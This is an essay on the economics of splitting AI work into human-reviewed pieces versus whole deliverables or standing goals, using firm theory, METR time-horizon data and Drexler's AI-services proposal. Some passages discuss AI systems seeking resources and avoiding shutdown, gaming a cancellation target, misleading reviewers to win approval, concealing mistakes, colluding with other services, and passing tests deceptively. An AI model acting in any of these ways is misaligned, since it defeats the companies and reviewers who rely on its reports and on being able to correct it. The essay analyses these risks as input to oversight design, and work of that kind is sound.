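# What it costs to keep people dividing, reviewing and reassembling the work of AI systems

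## What it means to divide AI work into reviewed pieces

An organisation that uses AI for office work, programming or research has to decide how much of a job to hand over at a time. It can give an AI system one small piece at a time and have a person check each result before anyone builds on it, or it can state the goal and leave the system to work out the rest. Working in pieces keeps a person in charge of how the parts fit together, but it takes up that person's time and makes everyone else wait for each check. Economists and AI safety researchers disagree about whether firms will keep paying people to do this.

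The head of sales at a fictional subscription company asks a data analyst why so many customers are leaving. The analyst's job has five steps: define the question, fetch the data, build the analysis, draft the report, and present it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same five steps, for a data scientist, to illustrate an economic model of automation.

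### Three ways to hand over the job

Suppose first that the analyst reviews every piece. The analyst personally decides to ask which of last year's new customers cancelled within six months and what they had in common. The analyst then asks an AI system for the data, specifying the tables, the dates and what counts as a cancellation. The system returns a table, but the analyst notices that it includes people who only switched to a cheaper plan, and sends it back. Once the table is right, the analyst asks for the analysis, and once the analysis is sound, for the report. Each of these three outputs is a *judged deliverable*, a bounded output that a person accepts or rejects before anyone uses it. Each also comes with a *checkpoint*, a point at which work stops until a person has reviewed the output.

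Alternatively, the analyst can hand over the three middle steps in one request and read only the finished report. Demirer and colleagues set up their example this way, with people doing the first and last steps and checking the AI system's work once, at the draft. The report is then a *whole deliverable*, meaning the complete product of a goal, made by the AI system without review of its parts and judged by a person once at the end. The system may still have counted the plan-switchers, but the analyst now sees that mistake as a percentage in the middle of a paragraph, and the percentage may look reasonable.

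A third possibility is that the company skips the report and makes the AI system responsible for keeping customer losses down. The system monitors the billing records, decides which questions to ask, offers discounts, writes to customers who seem about to leave, and does the same next month. This is a *standing goal*, a continuing responsibility for a result in the world, with no single output to judge. The analyst's first and last steps, defining the question and presenting the findings, mostly disappear because the system chooses its own questions and can act without persuading anyone first. People can still cap the discount budget, check the monthly figures or switch the system off, but the discounts will already have gone out by the time they look.

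Some cases combine a standing goal with reviewed deliverables. For example, the company could let the system pursue lower losses all year but require a manager to approve each discount campaign. The manager's control then depends on how much of the system's activity goes through these approvals. A whole deliverable is still different from a standing goal, because the analyst can throw the report away before it affects any customer, however long it took to make.

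### The four parts of integration cost

*Integration cost* is the human time and delay that go into splitting a goal, reviewing the pieces and reassembling them. It has four parts, and no one person bears all four.

*Splitting* the work takes the analyst time and expertise. To ask for the right data, the analyst has to work out in advance what the analysis will need, down to the definition of a cancellation. A person who could not have done the analysis may not know what to ask for.

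*Reviewing* also falls to the analyst, at least at first. If the analyst skims and misses an error, the consequences fall on the head of sales, who acts on a wrong number, and eventually on the company.

*Reassembling* is easy to forget, because it involves catching problems that reviewing each piece separately doesn't reveal. For example, the data table might have one row per contract while the analysis assumes one row per customer. Each piece looks fine by itself, and in this arrangement the analyst also has to notice that they don't fit together.

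*Waiting* for the analyst's review mostly hurts the rest of the company. While a finished table sits in the analyst's inbox, the head of sales has no answer and customers keep leaving. The analyst, who has moved on to other work, also loses some time remembering where things stood. The AI system's idle time costs next to nothing.

To illustrate how these add up, suppose the AI system needs ten minutes for each of the three middle steps, every output passes its first review, and a finished output waits an average of two hours for the analyst.

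| Part of the cost | Who pays | Every piece reviewed | One whole deliverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting and specifying | Analyst | 1 h 30 min | 45 min |
| Reviewing | Analyst | 1 h | 1 h |
| Reassembling | Analyst | 30 min | none |
| Waiting | Head of sales, company | 6 h | 2 h |
| Total, with 30 min of AI work | | 9 h 30 min | 4 h 15 min |

The analyst's time falls from three hours to an hour and three quarters. The delay changes more, though timesheets don't record it. These results depend on the assumptions. An analyst who answers within five minutes removes most of the waiting, and a report that fails its only review may mean redoing the whole job.

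Figures of this kind are scarce. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, says that learning how much AI speeds up research would require recording the time a person spends writing requests, waiting for the system, checking its output and doing parts of the work by hand. It adds that this would take much richer data, such as screen recordings, than its tests supply. METR's list is close to the one above, except that it counts the time a person waits for the system. When the system is fast and the analyst is busy, most of the waiting is for the analyst.

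Giving an AI system a standing goal removes most of these costs in their present form but adds others. Someone has to set limits on what the system may do, watch for trouble, and repair any harm it has done to customers by the time someone notices.

### Objectives that end with an output, and objectives about the world

The arrangements also differ in what the AI system is asked to achieve. A system meets an *output-directed objective* once it produces the required kind of output, such as a report on last year's cancellations. It meets a *world-directed objective* only when the world is in a certain state, such as when monthly cancellations are below two per cent.

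The size of a job doesn't determine whether its objective is to produce an output or to bring about some state of the world. A four-hundred-page audit is an output, while a thermostat has a world-directed objective, in a thin sense. People worry about world-directed objectives when the system pursuing them has broad abilities and many ways to act, which a thermostat lacks.

Some safety researchers would therefore rather build AI that only produces outputs for people to judge. One version is Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines these as systems that deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, unlike an agent with open-ended goals.

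The main argument for this preference is that an ongoing aim gives a system more reason to seek resources and avoid being shut down than a finite task does. If the aim is to keep customer losses down, almost anything that happens at the company can affect the system's success, including the discount budget, its access to customer accounts, and whether a manager shuts it off next quarter. A capable system that pursues this aim competently has a reason to try to control all of these, even though nobody asked it to. If the aim is to produce a report, most of these reasons end once the work is finished, because shutting the system down the next morning wouldn't undo the report.

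Dividing the work also gives people a chance to reject bad shortcuts. One easy way to reduce cancellations is to make the cancel button hard to find. A system with a standing goal and control of the website might do that, whereas if a system writing a report recommended it, the analyst and the head of sales could turn it down. Review can stop a bad idea that the system doesn't flag, as long as someone who understands why it is bad sees it in time.

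The most serious gap in this argument is that "output-directed" describes the objective the company assigned. Training may have left the system with some other tendency, and no wording of the request rules that out.

A related problem is that a system can pursue approval itself. If its goal is to write a report that the analyst will accept, rather than an accurate one, it can succeed by misleading the analyst. If people want accurate reports but train a system by rewarding whatever reviewers accept, they may get a system that pursues acceptance instead.

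A bounded task also doesn't keep the AI system from acting before the review. To fetch the data, the system logs in to company databases and runs code on them, and it could damage something there hours before it produces anything to review. The longer the task, the more the system does between checkpoints. Assigning a whole deliverable therefore gives less protection than reviewing the work piece by piece, even though the objective is still output-directed.

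Most of this doesn't remove the reviewer's right to reject an output before it takes effect. That right is least useful when the reviewer can't tell a good output from a bad one.

### If the arrangement is expensive, will firms keep it?

The company in the example will look mostly at its own costs. Suppose piece-by-piece review takes three hours of the analyst's time and delays the answer by a day, while a competitor gets a comparable answer before lunch. The company would then face pressure to change, whatever safety researchers would prefer. The economic question is how strong that pressure is and how far it extends.

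"How far" matters because the company could make two different changes. It could stop reviewing the data and the analysis and judge only the report, or it could drop the report and give the system the standing goal. An argument that intermediate reviews cost too much supports the move to a whole deliverable, but doesn't by itself support the move to a standing goal. For that, the company would also need to conclude that the final judgement, made before anything reaches a customer, costs more than it is worth. People who expect firms to hand over whole goals sometimes mean one of these changes and sometimes the other.

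This matters because AI systems can increasingly manage the three middle steps unaided. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, reports that the abilities of public models that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes half the time. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at around four hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20. Horizons had grown about sixfold in the previous nine months.

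METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an AI system's time horizon, the task length at which the system has a 50% chance of success. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

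The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a system can complete, not how long it can work alone. On tasks they complete, AI systems usually finish several times faster than people. Succeeding "half the time" is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older system with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An analyst who knew which tasks the system did reliably could delegate them without reviewing the results, but analysts usually don't know.

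METR's tasks are also tidier than the analyst's. They are self-contained, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have success criteria that a computer can check. The people METR timed were new to the material, as a freelancer would be, so an employee who already knows the company's databases would often be faster.

Evidence from inside organisations is more mixed than the trend in time horizons, and suggests that AI systems can complete some tasks that would take a person days yet fail at others that would take hours. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes systems that carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would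 take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Yet in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, and fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

So a firm can't assume that every task shorter than a system's horizon is safe to delegate. As METR notes about its own measure, some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time, because failures are costly and hard to spot. METR also doubts that longer horizons reduce human work in proportion. A system that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take longer to fix. The analyst in the example might be interrupted less often but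 spend an afternoon on each interruption.

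## What the economics of the firm says about dividing work

Companies had to decide how closely to direct people's work long before they had AI systems. Economists have written about the division of labour since Adam Smith, and since the 1930s they have also written about why managers direct some work themselves and buy the rest. Much of this research applies to AI systems, but the parts that depend on workers wanting money and disliking a loss of control apply poorly.

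### Directing work and buying it

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why so much production happens inside firms, where a manager tells people what to do, if prices can coordinate it. He answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out the prices and negotiate a contract, then do both again for the next purchase. Economists use the term *transaction costs* for the costs of arranging, specifying, monitoring and enforcing an exchange, apart from the cost of doing the work.

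Employment avoids many of them. An employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits, and the employer settles the details later. Coase thought this mattered most for services that run over a long period, because the further ahead buyers have to plan, the less they can specify. The supplier may not care which of several courses to take, but the buyer will, and doesn't yet know which one to ask for.

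Directing people also costs money, and Coase expected this cost to rise as a firm grew, because the owner would have more to organise and would make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment, especially when the activities were far apart or unlike each other. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market or having another firm organise it. Suppose the subscription company needs customer surveys, and the survey work itself costs the same whoever does it. Arranging and checking an outside survey takes ten hours of staff time, while managing one in-house takes six, so the company should run its own. But if an overstretched manager would need twelve hours to manage the tenth survey, the company should buy that one.

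Reviewing AI work piece by piece resembles Coase's employment relation, since the analyst settles details as they come up. Assigning a whole deliverable is more like hiring a contractor, who, as Coase noted, earns a fixed sum without taking direction. Setting a standing goal fits neither well, because the company sets limits, as an employer does, but the AI system fills in the details. In all three cases, a company can reason at the margin, as Coase did, and keep a checkpoint only if it prevents more loss than it costs.

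### Who decides what the contract left out

In *Transaction-Cost Economics*, Williamson (1979) argued that how hard an exchange is to arrange depends on uncertainty, on how often the exchange recurs, and on investments that lose most of their value if the relationship ends.

Uncertainty makes a complete contract impossible, or at least too expensive, because nobody can list everything that might happen. Frequency matters because special arrangements, such as an in-house department, cost money to set up, and repeated business is more likely to recover that money. The investments matter because they make it hard for the buyer and supplier to part. A buyer may have a dozen suppliers to choose from at first, but once one of them has built equipment and trained staff for this buyer's product, leaving is expensive for both. Whenever conditions change, they can then haggle over who gets the gain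 from adapting.

The subscription company has the same difficulties when it specifies work for an AI system. It can't foresee every oddity in the billing records. Writing out exactly what counts as a cancellation may be worth the effort if the analysis runs every month, but probably isn't if it runs once. Tuning its instructions and databases to one supplier's system also makes it harder for the company to switch if that supplier raises its prices.

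Williamson's explanation left unclear why buying a supplier would help, since a supplier who bargains hard as an independent owner doesn't become selfless on joining the buyer's payroll. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, answered that a purchase changes who holds the *residual control rights*, the rights to decide whatever the contract doesn't settle. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a number of copies from a printer. If demand is high and the contract doesn't mention a second print run, the owner of the press decides whether there will be one. In their account, buying the press gives the publisher the decisions the contract left out, but doesn't make contracts cheaper to write or reveal new information.

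*Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The contract requires pure coal but can't list every impurity. Ten years later ash turns out to matter, and the mine may be within its rights to supply coal with a lot of it. There is no other mine nearby, so the plant's owner has to pay whatever the mine's owner demands for cleaner coal. If the plant's owner had bought the mine, it could have ordered the cleaner coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would have less reason to think of improvements, because the new owner could veto them or take part of the gain. Who should own the mine depends on whose effort matters more.

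A goal is a very incomplete contract. "Keep cancellations below two per cent" doesn't specify whether to offer discounts to people who weren't planning to leave, or what to do about an account whose holder has died. An AI system with a standing goal makes these choices itself, unless a manager has to approve them. The company still owns the accounts and has the legal right to overrule the system, but the system has control in practice because it meets each question first and may act before any person knows about it.

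The theory also stops being a good guide here. In Grossman and Hart's model, both sides see the unforeseen event and renegotiate at no cost, so they always reach an efficient decision given the investments they have already made. Ownership only affects how they share the gains, and therefore how much each invests beforehand. The model leaves out the main danger in handing over a goal, which is that nobody notices a bad decision until it is too late to change it, such as when the system has already sent a letter.

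### Will AI make firms smaller or larger?

Coase expected the telephone to make firms larger by making distant operations easier to manage. In a footnote he added that most inventions also make markets cheaper to use, so the effect on firm size depends on whether the cost of managing or the cost of using markets falls more. The same uncertainty appears in two chapters by economists in one book on transformative AI.

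*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the cost of using markets. AI agents could learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low cost, and the chapter suggests that this may significantly shift what firms make and what they buy. If market costs alone fell, firms would shrink under Coase's rule. But lower costs can also lead to too many transactions. Now that applying for a job takes little effort, many employers report several times as many applications as before, and someone has to sort through them.

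Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, apply the theory of residual control and expect AI to make firms larger. In their example, a café manager knows what the neighbourhood likes. While nobody else can acquire that knowledge, it is better for the manager to own the café, because ownership rewards the effort of learning. Once AI can record the knowledge and send it to headquarters, the gain from coordinating many cafés becomes more important. In their model, headquarters should own everything if λ > 1 + 3α, where λ is how much joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort and α is the share of that value the manager could obtain alone. If α is one half, for example, headquarters should own the café when λ is above 2.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can also be better at lower values of λ.

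Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their predictions, which include more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. Since AI lowers both kinds of cost, neither chapter establishes in which direction firms will change. A firm's size is also a poor guide to how much its people review. If a headquarters takes over the decisions of a thousand café managers, it doesn't gain those managers' time, so AI will make most of the decisions unless the headquarters hires people to make them.

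Shahidi and colleagues expect that change to come in stages. Firms would first use agents for separate tasks and leave decision rights where they were. People would then spend less time on routine steps and more on judgement and oversight, and eventually firms would redesign the whole process around the agents. This is a forecast, and Coase's argument does not imply that a firm must reach the last stage.

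### How finely to divide a job

Becker and Murphy (1994, first published 1992) argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of combining specialists often limits specialisation more than the size of the market, which Smith considered the main limit. In their model, a product requires many tasks, and the least productive task sets the output of the whole. A team of *n* people divides the tasks equally. In a larger team, each person has fewer tasks, spends more time learning each one and becomes better at it, but the team is harder to coordinate.

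Net output per worker is *B*(*n*) − *C*(*n*), where *B* is what each worker produces in a team of *n* and *C* is the coordination cost per worker. The best team size is the one at which dividing the work among one more person adds as much to *B* as to *C*.

Suppose output per worker is 10√*n* and the coordination cost is *n*. Adding a worker then raises output per worker by about 5/√*n* and the cost by 1, so the best team size is 25. The 25th worker adds about 1.01 to output per worker, just enough to cover the added cost, while the 26th adds only 0.99.

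| Coordination cost per worker | Best team size | Output per worker | Cost at that size | Net output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*/2 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| *n* | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 2*n* | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Doubling the coordination cost cuts the best team size from 25 people to about 6. A firm that kept all 25 would spend its entire output on coordination. The drop is this large because of the square root, and a different function would give different numbers. But in general, when coordination becomes more expensive relative to the gains from dividing work, firms should divide it into fewer, larger pieces.

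The model treats all tasks as equally connected, but in real jobs some ways of dividing the work need much less coordination than others. Becker and Murphy point out that a historian who studied only three or four years of history would know them extremely well but would constantly have to consult other specialists, because events continue past those years. Historians therefore study longer, more self-contained periods. Most paediatricians don't specialise in a single disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists to find out. The exceptions are diseases such as cancer, which take extensive knowledge to detect and treat.

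The subscription company's analysis depends on what each row of its data stands for, so the data and analysis are connected, as the historian's years are. If different people or systems do the two steps, they also lose time when work passes between them, which is called a *hand-off cost*. Dividing the job by country would probably be cheaper if the company's billing works differently in each.

### Managers who handle only the exceptions

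Luis Garicano's model of 2000 explains how an organisation can use expert knowledge without having its experts do all the work. Workers deal with the ordinary problems and pass on the ones they can't solve to a manager who knows more. The number of workers a manager can support is

1 / (help time × share of tasks needing help),

where help time is a fraction of the time a task takes. If help takes a quarter of a task's time and every task needs it, one manager can support four workers. If only one task in five needs help, the same manager can support 20.

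In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014) survey the research that grew out of this idea and report that early empirical work confirmed many of its main implications. The idea is appealing for AI because a firm could let AI systems do the ordinary tasks and keep a few people for exceptions. Those people would not have to review every piece of work, but would still use their judgement where it matters most.

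The arithmetic depends on workers knowing when they need help. Suppose each task takes an AI system an hour, one task in five is too hard for it, and helping with a hard task takes a manager 15 minutes. If the system flags every hard task, the manager spends an average of three minutes per task and can supervise 20 systems. If it flags only three-quarters of them, the rest look like ordinary finished work, so the manager has to check every unflagged task to find them. Those checks raise the average to 5.55 minutes if each takes three minutes, which reduces the number of systems the manager can supervise to about 11, and the manager will still miss errors that take longer than three minutes to find.

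Making exceptions rarer also helps less if each one then takes longer to fix, as METR warned. If a better system needs help half as often but each problem takes the manager twice as long, the manager can still support only 20.

Hart and Moore (1999), in *On the Design of Hierarchies*, start from a similar shortage. A firm's owners have ultimate authority but too little time to use it, so they delegate to subordinates, who also run out of time and delegate further. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. A manager with formal authority who has studied the options chooses among them, but one who hasn't will often do best to accept a better-informed subordinate's recommendation, because an uninformed choice could be much worse. The subordinate then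 has real authority over the decision.

Suppose ten proposals arrive each week and a manager has time to study eight. The subordinate effectively decides at most two. If 40 proposals arrive and each takes as long to study as before, the manager still understands only eight and the subordinate may decide the other 32, even though the rules haven't changed and the manager signs all 40. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates. An AI system that produces more work more quickly adds to both, even if reviewers remain as careful as before, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much control people have.

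The loss of control has a benefit in their model, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. A manager who studies every proposal may therefore receive fewer good ones.

### Rewarding what the firm can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied workers with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Paying workers for the measured tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on anything the test doesn't cover.

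An analyst might be able to spend each hour either producing reports or checking them, and find both equally tiring. The company can count the reports but can't observe how carefully the analyst checks them. In this simple case, even a small bonus per report gives the analyst a reason to spend every hour producing reports. The company may do better to pay a flat salary and rely on the analyst's willingness to do the job properly. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can explain fixed wages even where output can be measured well and workers respond strongly to incentives.

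This result also applies to AI systems, but the remedy of a flat salary does not. Developers train AI systems by rewarding some outputs over others, so a system can learn to produce what the reward measures at the expense of what it misses. If training rewarded every output equally, as a flat salary does, the system would learn nothing. Developers therefore have to improve the measure or find another way to teach what it leaves out.

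A standing goal also makes the problem worse after training. The company can count cancellations each month, but it can't easily count the customers who stayed and now resent it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis of job design suggests separating easily measured tasks from hard-to-measure ones as a partial answer, so that strong incentives for the first don't draw effort away from the second. The company could give the AI system a target for sending renewal notices on time, and leave decisions about difficult customers to someone without a target.

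### When the worker is an AI system

An AI system draws no wage, and Shahidi and colleagues note that it gets no utility from money even when someone programs it to pursue money. An important reason for firms to give people control is to motivate them. Hart's mine manager has fewer ideas after losing the right to profit from them, and Aghion and Tirole's subordinates try less hard when their superiors overrule them. Firms don't need to motivate AI systems this way, since an analyst can reject ten of an AI system's suggestions without discouraging it from making a good eleventh. The case for handing over goals to an AI system therefore has to depend on the shortage of human time and on any advantage the system has in making the decisions.

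Incentives still matter for the people around the AI system. Its supplier may put less work into adapting it if the customer keeps all the gains. Employees may stop learning a job in which they no longer decide anything.

Hart's point about replaceable managers also applies to AI systems. Buying the coal mine is worth little if its manager is indispensable, because the manager can demand a huge raise for following an order. An AI system's supplier might make a similar demand. If nobody else understands how the system has been running the discount programme, the company's right to replace it is worth much less than it appears.

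Williamson attributed the expense of incomplete contracts to opportunism, which he defined as self-interest seeking "with guile". Without opportunism, he argued, the difficulties would vanish, because both sides could sign a general clause promising to behave responsibly and fill the gaps as they arose. If an AI system has no interests of its own, a company might expect a similar general instruction to be enough.

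But Williamson's honest parties fill the gaps without error, which takes more than honesty. Shahidi and colleagues describe two other ways an agent can get a person's wishes wrong: the person may be unable to state them fully, or the agent may misunderstand what was stated. They expect better models to reduce the misunderstandings, but the limits on what people can state may remain. If the head of sales has never considered whether a customer who switched to a cheaper plan has "left", even a perfectly honest system would have to ask or guess.

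However, honest errors are cheaper to manage than guile. A reviewer who expects only honest errors can check a sample to learn something about the rest. If the system may be concealing its mistakes, a clean sample is much weaker evidence. A system that has learned in training to pursue approval can behave opportunistically in this sense without wanting a wage. So whether Williamson's result holds depends partly on whether the system conceals its mistakes, which a company usually can't tell from the outputs alone.

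The same distinction applies to Becker and Murphy's coordination costs. These include shirking and "hold-up", in which one specialist extracts money from the others by threatening to withhold a necessary part. AI systems that belong to one company have little reason to do either. The costs also include breakdowns from poor coordination and misleading communication, which don't require bad motives and can happen whenever one system passes work to another.

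The benefit of dividing work changes more. In Becker and Murphy's model, people gain from specialising because each has limited time to learn. A company can copy a trained AI system, and every copy has the same skills. If specialisation brings no gain and coordination still has a cost, the best team size in the model is one. Some gain may remain, since a system might do better with narrower instructions. But the main reason for dividing a job among a data engineer, an analyst and a writer largely disappears when one system can do all three parts well.

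The model omits two other reasons to divide work. Copies of an AI system can work in parallel, so a company can analyse ten countries in the time it takes to analyse one. This doesn't help with steps that depend on each other, such as fetching data and then analysing it. A person may also want smaller pieces because they are easier to judge. Dividing dependent steps therefore mostly benefits the human reviewer, who also does much of the extra work it creates. Using copies makes that reviewer more important in one respect. Several people who count cancellations separately will probably disagree about the plan-switchers, and someone will raise the question. Copies of one system with the same instructions are more likely to make the same choice, so their agreement is poor evidence that the choice was right.

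Garicano's result applies best to AI systems, because it depends on the manager's time and hardly at all on the worker's motives. But a manager can support fewer workers when each one works faster. Suppose an AI system needs six minutes for a task that takes a person an hour, one task in five still needs help, and helping still takes 15 minutes. The system finishes ten tasks an hour and needs help with two of them, which takes half of the manager's hour. A manager who could support 20 people can therefore support only two AI systems, which together do as much work as the 20 people did. Adding a third system would lengthen the queue for help, but the manager could still answer only four requests an hour.

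A firm in that position can improve the system so that it needs help less often, reduce the time each answer takes, hire more people to give answers, or let some work through without an answer. By Coase's reasoning, it will choose whichever is cheapest at the margin. The theory does not imply that letting work through is always the cheapest choice.

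## The case that bounded AI services remain the cheaper arrangement

Many safety researchers in the 2010s expected advanced AI to be a single agent with broad goals, dangerous to build but so useful that someone would build it anyway. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) disputed that such an agent would be so useful. He argued that people want particular things from AI, such as a translation or a spacecraft design, and that a collection of AI services could supply them all. The limits on results, resources and time in LessWrong's definition of a service come from his report.

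No single service needs every skill, because the collection includes services that develop new ones. If the subscription company wants something that no service provides yet, it can ask for a new service. The collection can then do anything an all-purpose agent could, so the company gains nothing by taking on the agent's risks. Drexler still expected someone to build such an agent unless others prevented it, since many people want to and AI services would make it easier.

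### Why services might cost less

Drexler's case for efficiency starts with specialisation. Much of what people know falls into fields that have little to do with each other, so one person or system can learn organic chemistry while another learns financial management. A chemical company needs both, but whoever coordinates them needs only a small part of what each knows. He adds that a single system doing everything would still have to divide the work internally, where people couldn't see the divisions.

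Developers can also reuse services. They can put a good vision component in many products, and a component that has learned in one setting can help in another. For example, a driving system that learns only from roads will rarely see a child chase a ball, but a component that models how people behave can learn about this from playgrounds.

Reuse can also lower integration cost by reducing the time people spend advising AI systems. If *N* copies of a system pool what they learn, each accounts for only 1/*N* of the time needed to teach a lesson. Suppose a billing oddity takes a person ten minutes to explain, and 600 companies use the same kind of system. If each company's system learns alone, the explanations take 100 hours altogether. If the systems pool their lessons, one explanation is enough, which works out to one second per company. But this works only for questions with the same answer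 everywhere. Each company must decide for itself, for example, whether a customer who switched to a cheaper plan has "left".

Bounded services are also easier to test, because each is a fixed component with a narrow task. An agent with goals of its own might behave well in a test in order to pass it. Services that work well alone can still cause problems when combined, and Drexler himself warned that together they might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended.

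Buyers can ask several services for proposals and have other services criticise them. Bad advice then gets through only if the critics miss it or collude with the proposer. Collusion becomes harder as the number of services grows and as their training, information and tasks differ more.

Drexler thinks the same pressures make services safer. Developers who want good, cheap translations will select against systems that spend computation on anything else, and a translation system that tried to gather resources or avoid being shut down would waste computation. This argument is partly right, but the pressure affects only what developers measure. Learning to please a reviewer may take very little computation and raise the system's score.

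### Leaving the choice to people

Drexler expects competition to favour AI control in missile defence and high-speed trading, where a slow decision can lose, but he thinks quality matters more than speed in strategy. An AI system that could make an excellent strategic decision could instead offer several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could pick one almost at once. People can also approve fast responses in advance. A head of sales, for example, could set the rules for discounts once, and an AI system could apply them thousands of times.

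If he is right, people can stay in charge by making one choice per strategy, which is far less than reviewing each piece of work. But the choice gives them little control if the AI system has designed the options to steer them.

His remedy is for developers to score advice by how good the result would be if the client followed it. Suppose an honest proposal is worth 100 if the client follows it, which happens half the time, and an exaggerated one is worth only 80, but the client follows it 90 per cent of the time. If ignored advice is worth nothing, the honest proposal averages 50 and the exaggerated one 72, so a developer who rewards average results trains the system to exaggerate. Under his remedy, the developer compares 100 with 80 and rewards honesty.

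Drexler acknowledges that competition may undo this remedy. Clients choose advisers before they see the results, so the most appealing adviser may win more business than the most accurate one. Having many providers therefore helps a company more if it can judge their advice.

### The comparison with an economy

Some later commentators explain the services view by comparing AI with an economy. No single firm produces everything, because buying from a specialist is often cheaper than learning to do the work, and coordination costs rise as a firm grows. Similarly, an AI system that needs a legal opinion would call on a legal service rather than learn law.

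The commentators also use the analogy to answer the essayist Gwern Branwen's argument that AI tools will tend to become agents because agents perform better. They accept that this may be true but reply that added agency also has costs. For example, suppose the subscription company could let its reporting system send out discounts without approval. This would keep customers worth an extra $5,000 a month, but watching the system and repairing its mistakes would cost $7,000, so the company should leave it as a tool. If better systems brought that cost down to $3,000, the company should let it act. The reply gives a reason to doubt that agents will be the better choice everywhere, but doesn't establish how often tools will be.

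If AI makes large organisations easier to coordinate, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect, today's economy would be a poorer guide to how AI systems will divide their work.

### One general model for many tasks

The main objection to the services view comes from *economies of scope*, the savings from producing several things together. An airline flying passengers between two cities can carry freight on the same planes at little extra cost. General-purpose AI models may have a similar advantage, since the knowledge of language and reasoning that helps with one task helps with many others.

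Drexler's report came out two months before GPT-2, an early general language model from OpenAI, and didn't discuss foundation models, large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a 2023 retrospective on LessWrong, focuses on this gap and suggests that the core of his view may survive but needs an update.

Suppose a separate system for each task costs *s* to build, while a general model costs *g* to build and *a* to adapt to each task. The general model is cheaper once the number of tasks exceeds *g*/(*s* − *a*). If a separate system costs $10 million, the general model $450 million and each adaptation $1 million, the threshold is 50 tasks, and an economy has thousands.

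In the comments on the retrospective, one reader argues that AI could have developed as separate services but didn't, because three big laboratories each built one big model. The author accepts that the generality of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, counts against Drexler, but replies that people still used it as a bounded service. The author adds that human assistants are also general, yet human work is modular.

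The reply is right that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow task. Drexler made this point himself in 2019, using translation as his example. A translator needs to know something about chemistry, history and sport, but the job still ends when the text is finished. General models can therefore provide bounded services.

General models weaken the argument that specialists are cheaper, since dividing a job among several systems adds little skill when one can do every part well. But specialisation can still save money, because large models cost more to run. Suppose a company spends $20,000 on a smaller model for one task and saves two cents per use. It would recover the $20,000 after a million uses. A company that sorts millions of billing emails would gain, but one that analyses cancellations once a year would spend less by staying with the general model.

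### Drexler's later answer

In 2025 Drexler acknowledged that he had not foreseen how strong and general language models would become, but he still maintained that groups of specialists would replace single generalists. *Orchestrating Intelligence* (Drexler, 2025) bases much of this argument on the cost of training.

The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the amount of training text. Developers get the best results by increasing both in proportion, so a model ten times as large needs about a hundred times the computation. The same amount of computation can therefore train one large model or many small ones. The first three columns below follow his example, and the last follows from the same rule.

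| Parameters per model | Models for the same computation | Total parameters | Total training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 1 | 500 billion | 1× |
| 50 billion | 100 | 5 trillion | 10× |
| 5 billion | 10,000 | 50 trillion | 100× |

Together, the small models have far more capacity, and each is much cheaper to run. But they also need 10 or 100 times as much text in total, and a narrow field may not have enough. If they all learn language and reasoning from the same general text, they use part of their capacity to store the same things. Starting from an existing general model avoids much of this duplication but makes the small models dependent on that model.

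Drexler also names costs that the calculation leaves out. Someone has to choose the training data and judge the results, and the people who know a field rarely know how to train models. He thinks this is why developers have found it easier to keep enlarging general models, and he expects AI assistance to remove the obstacle.

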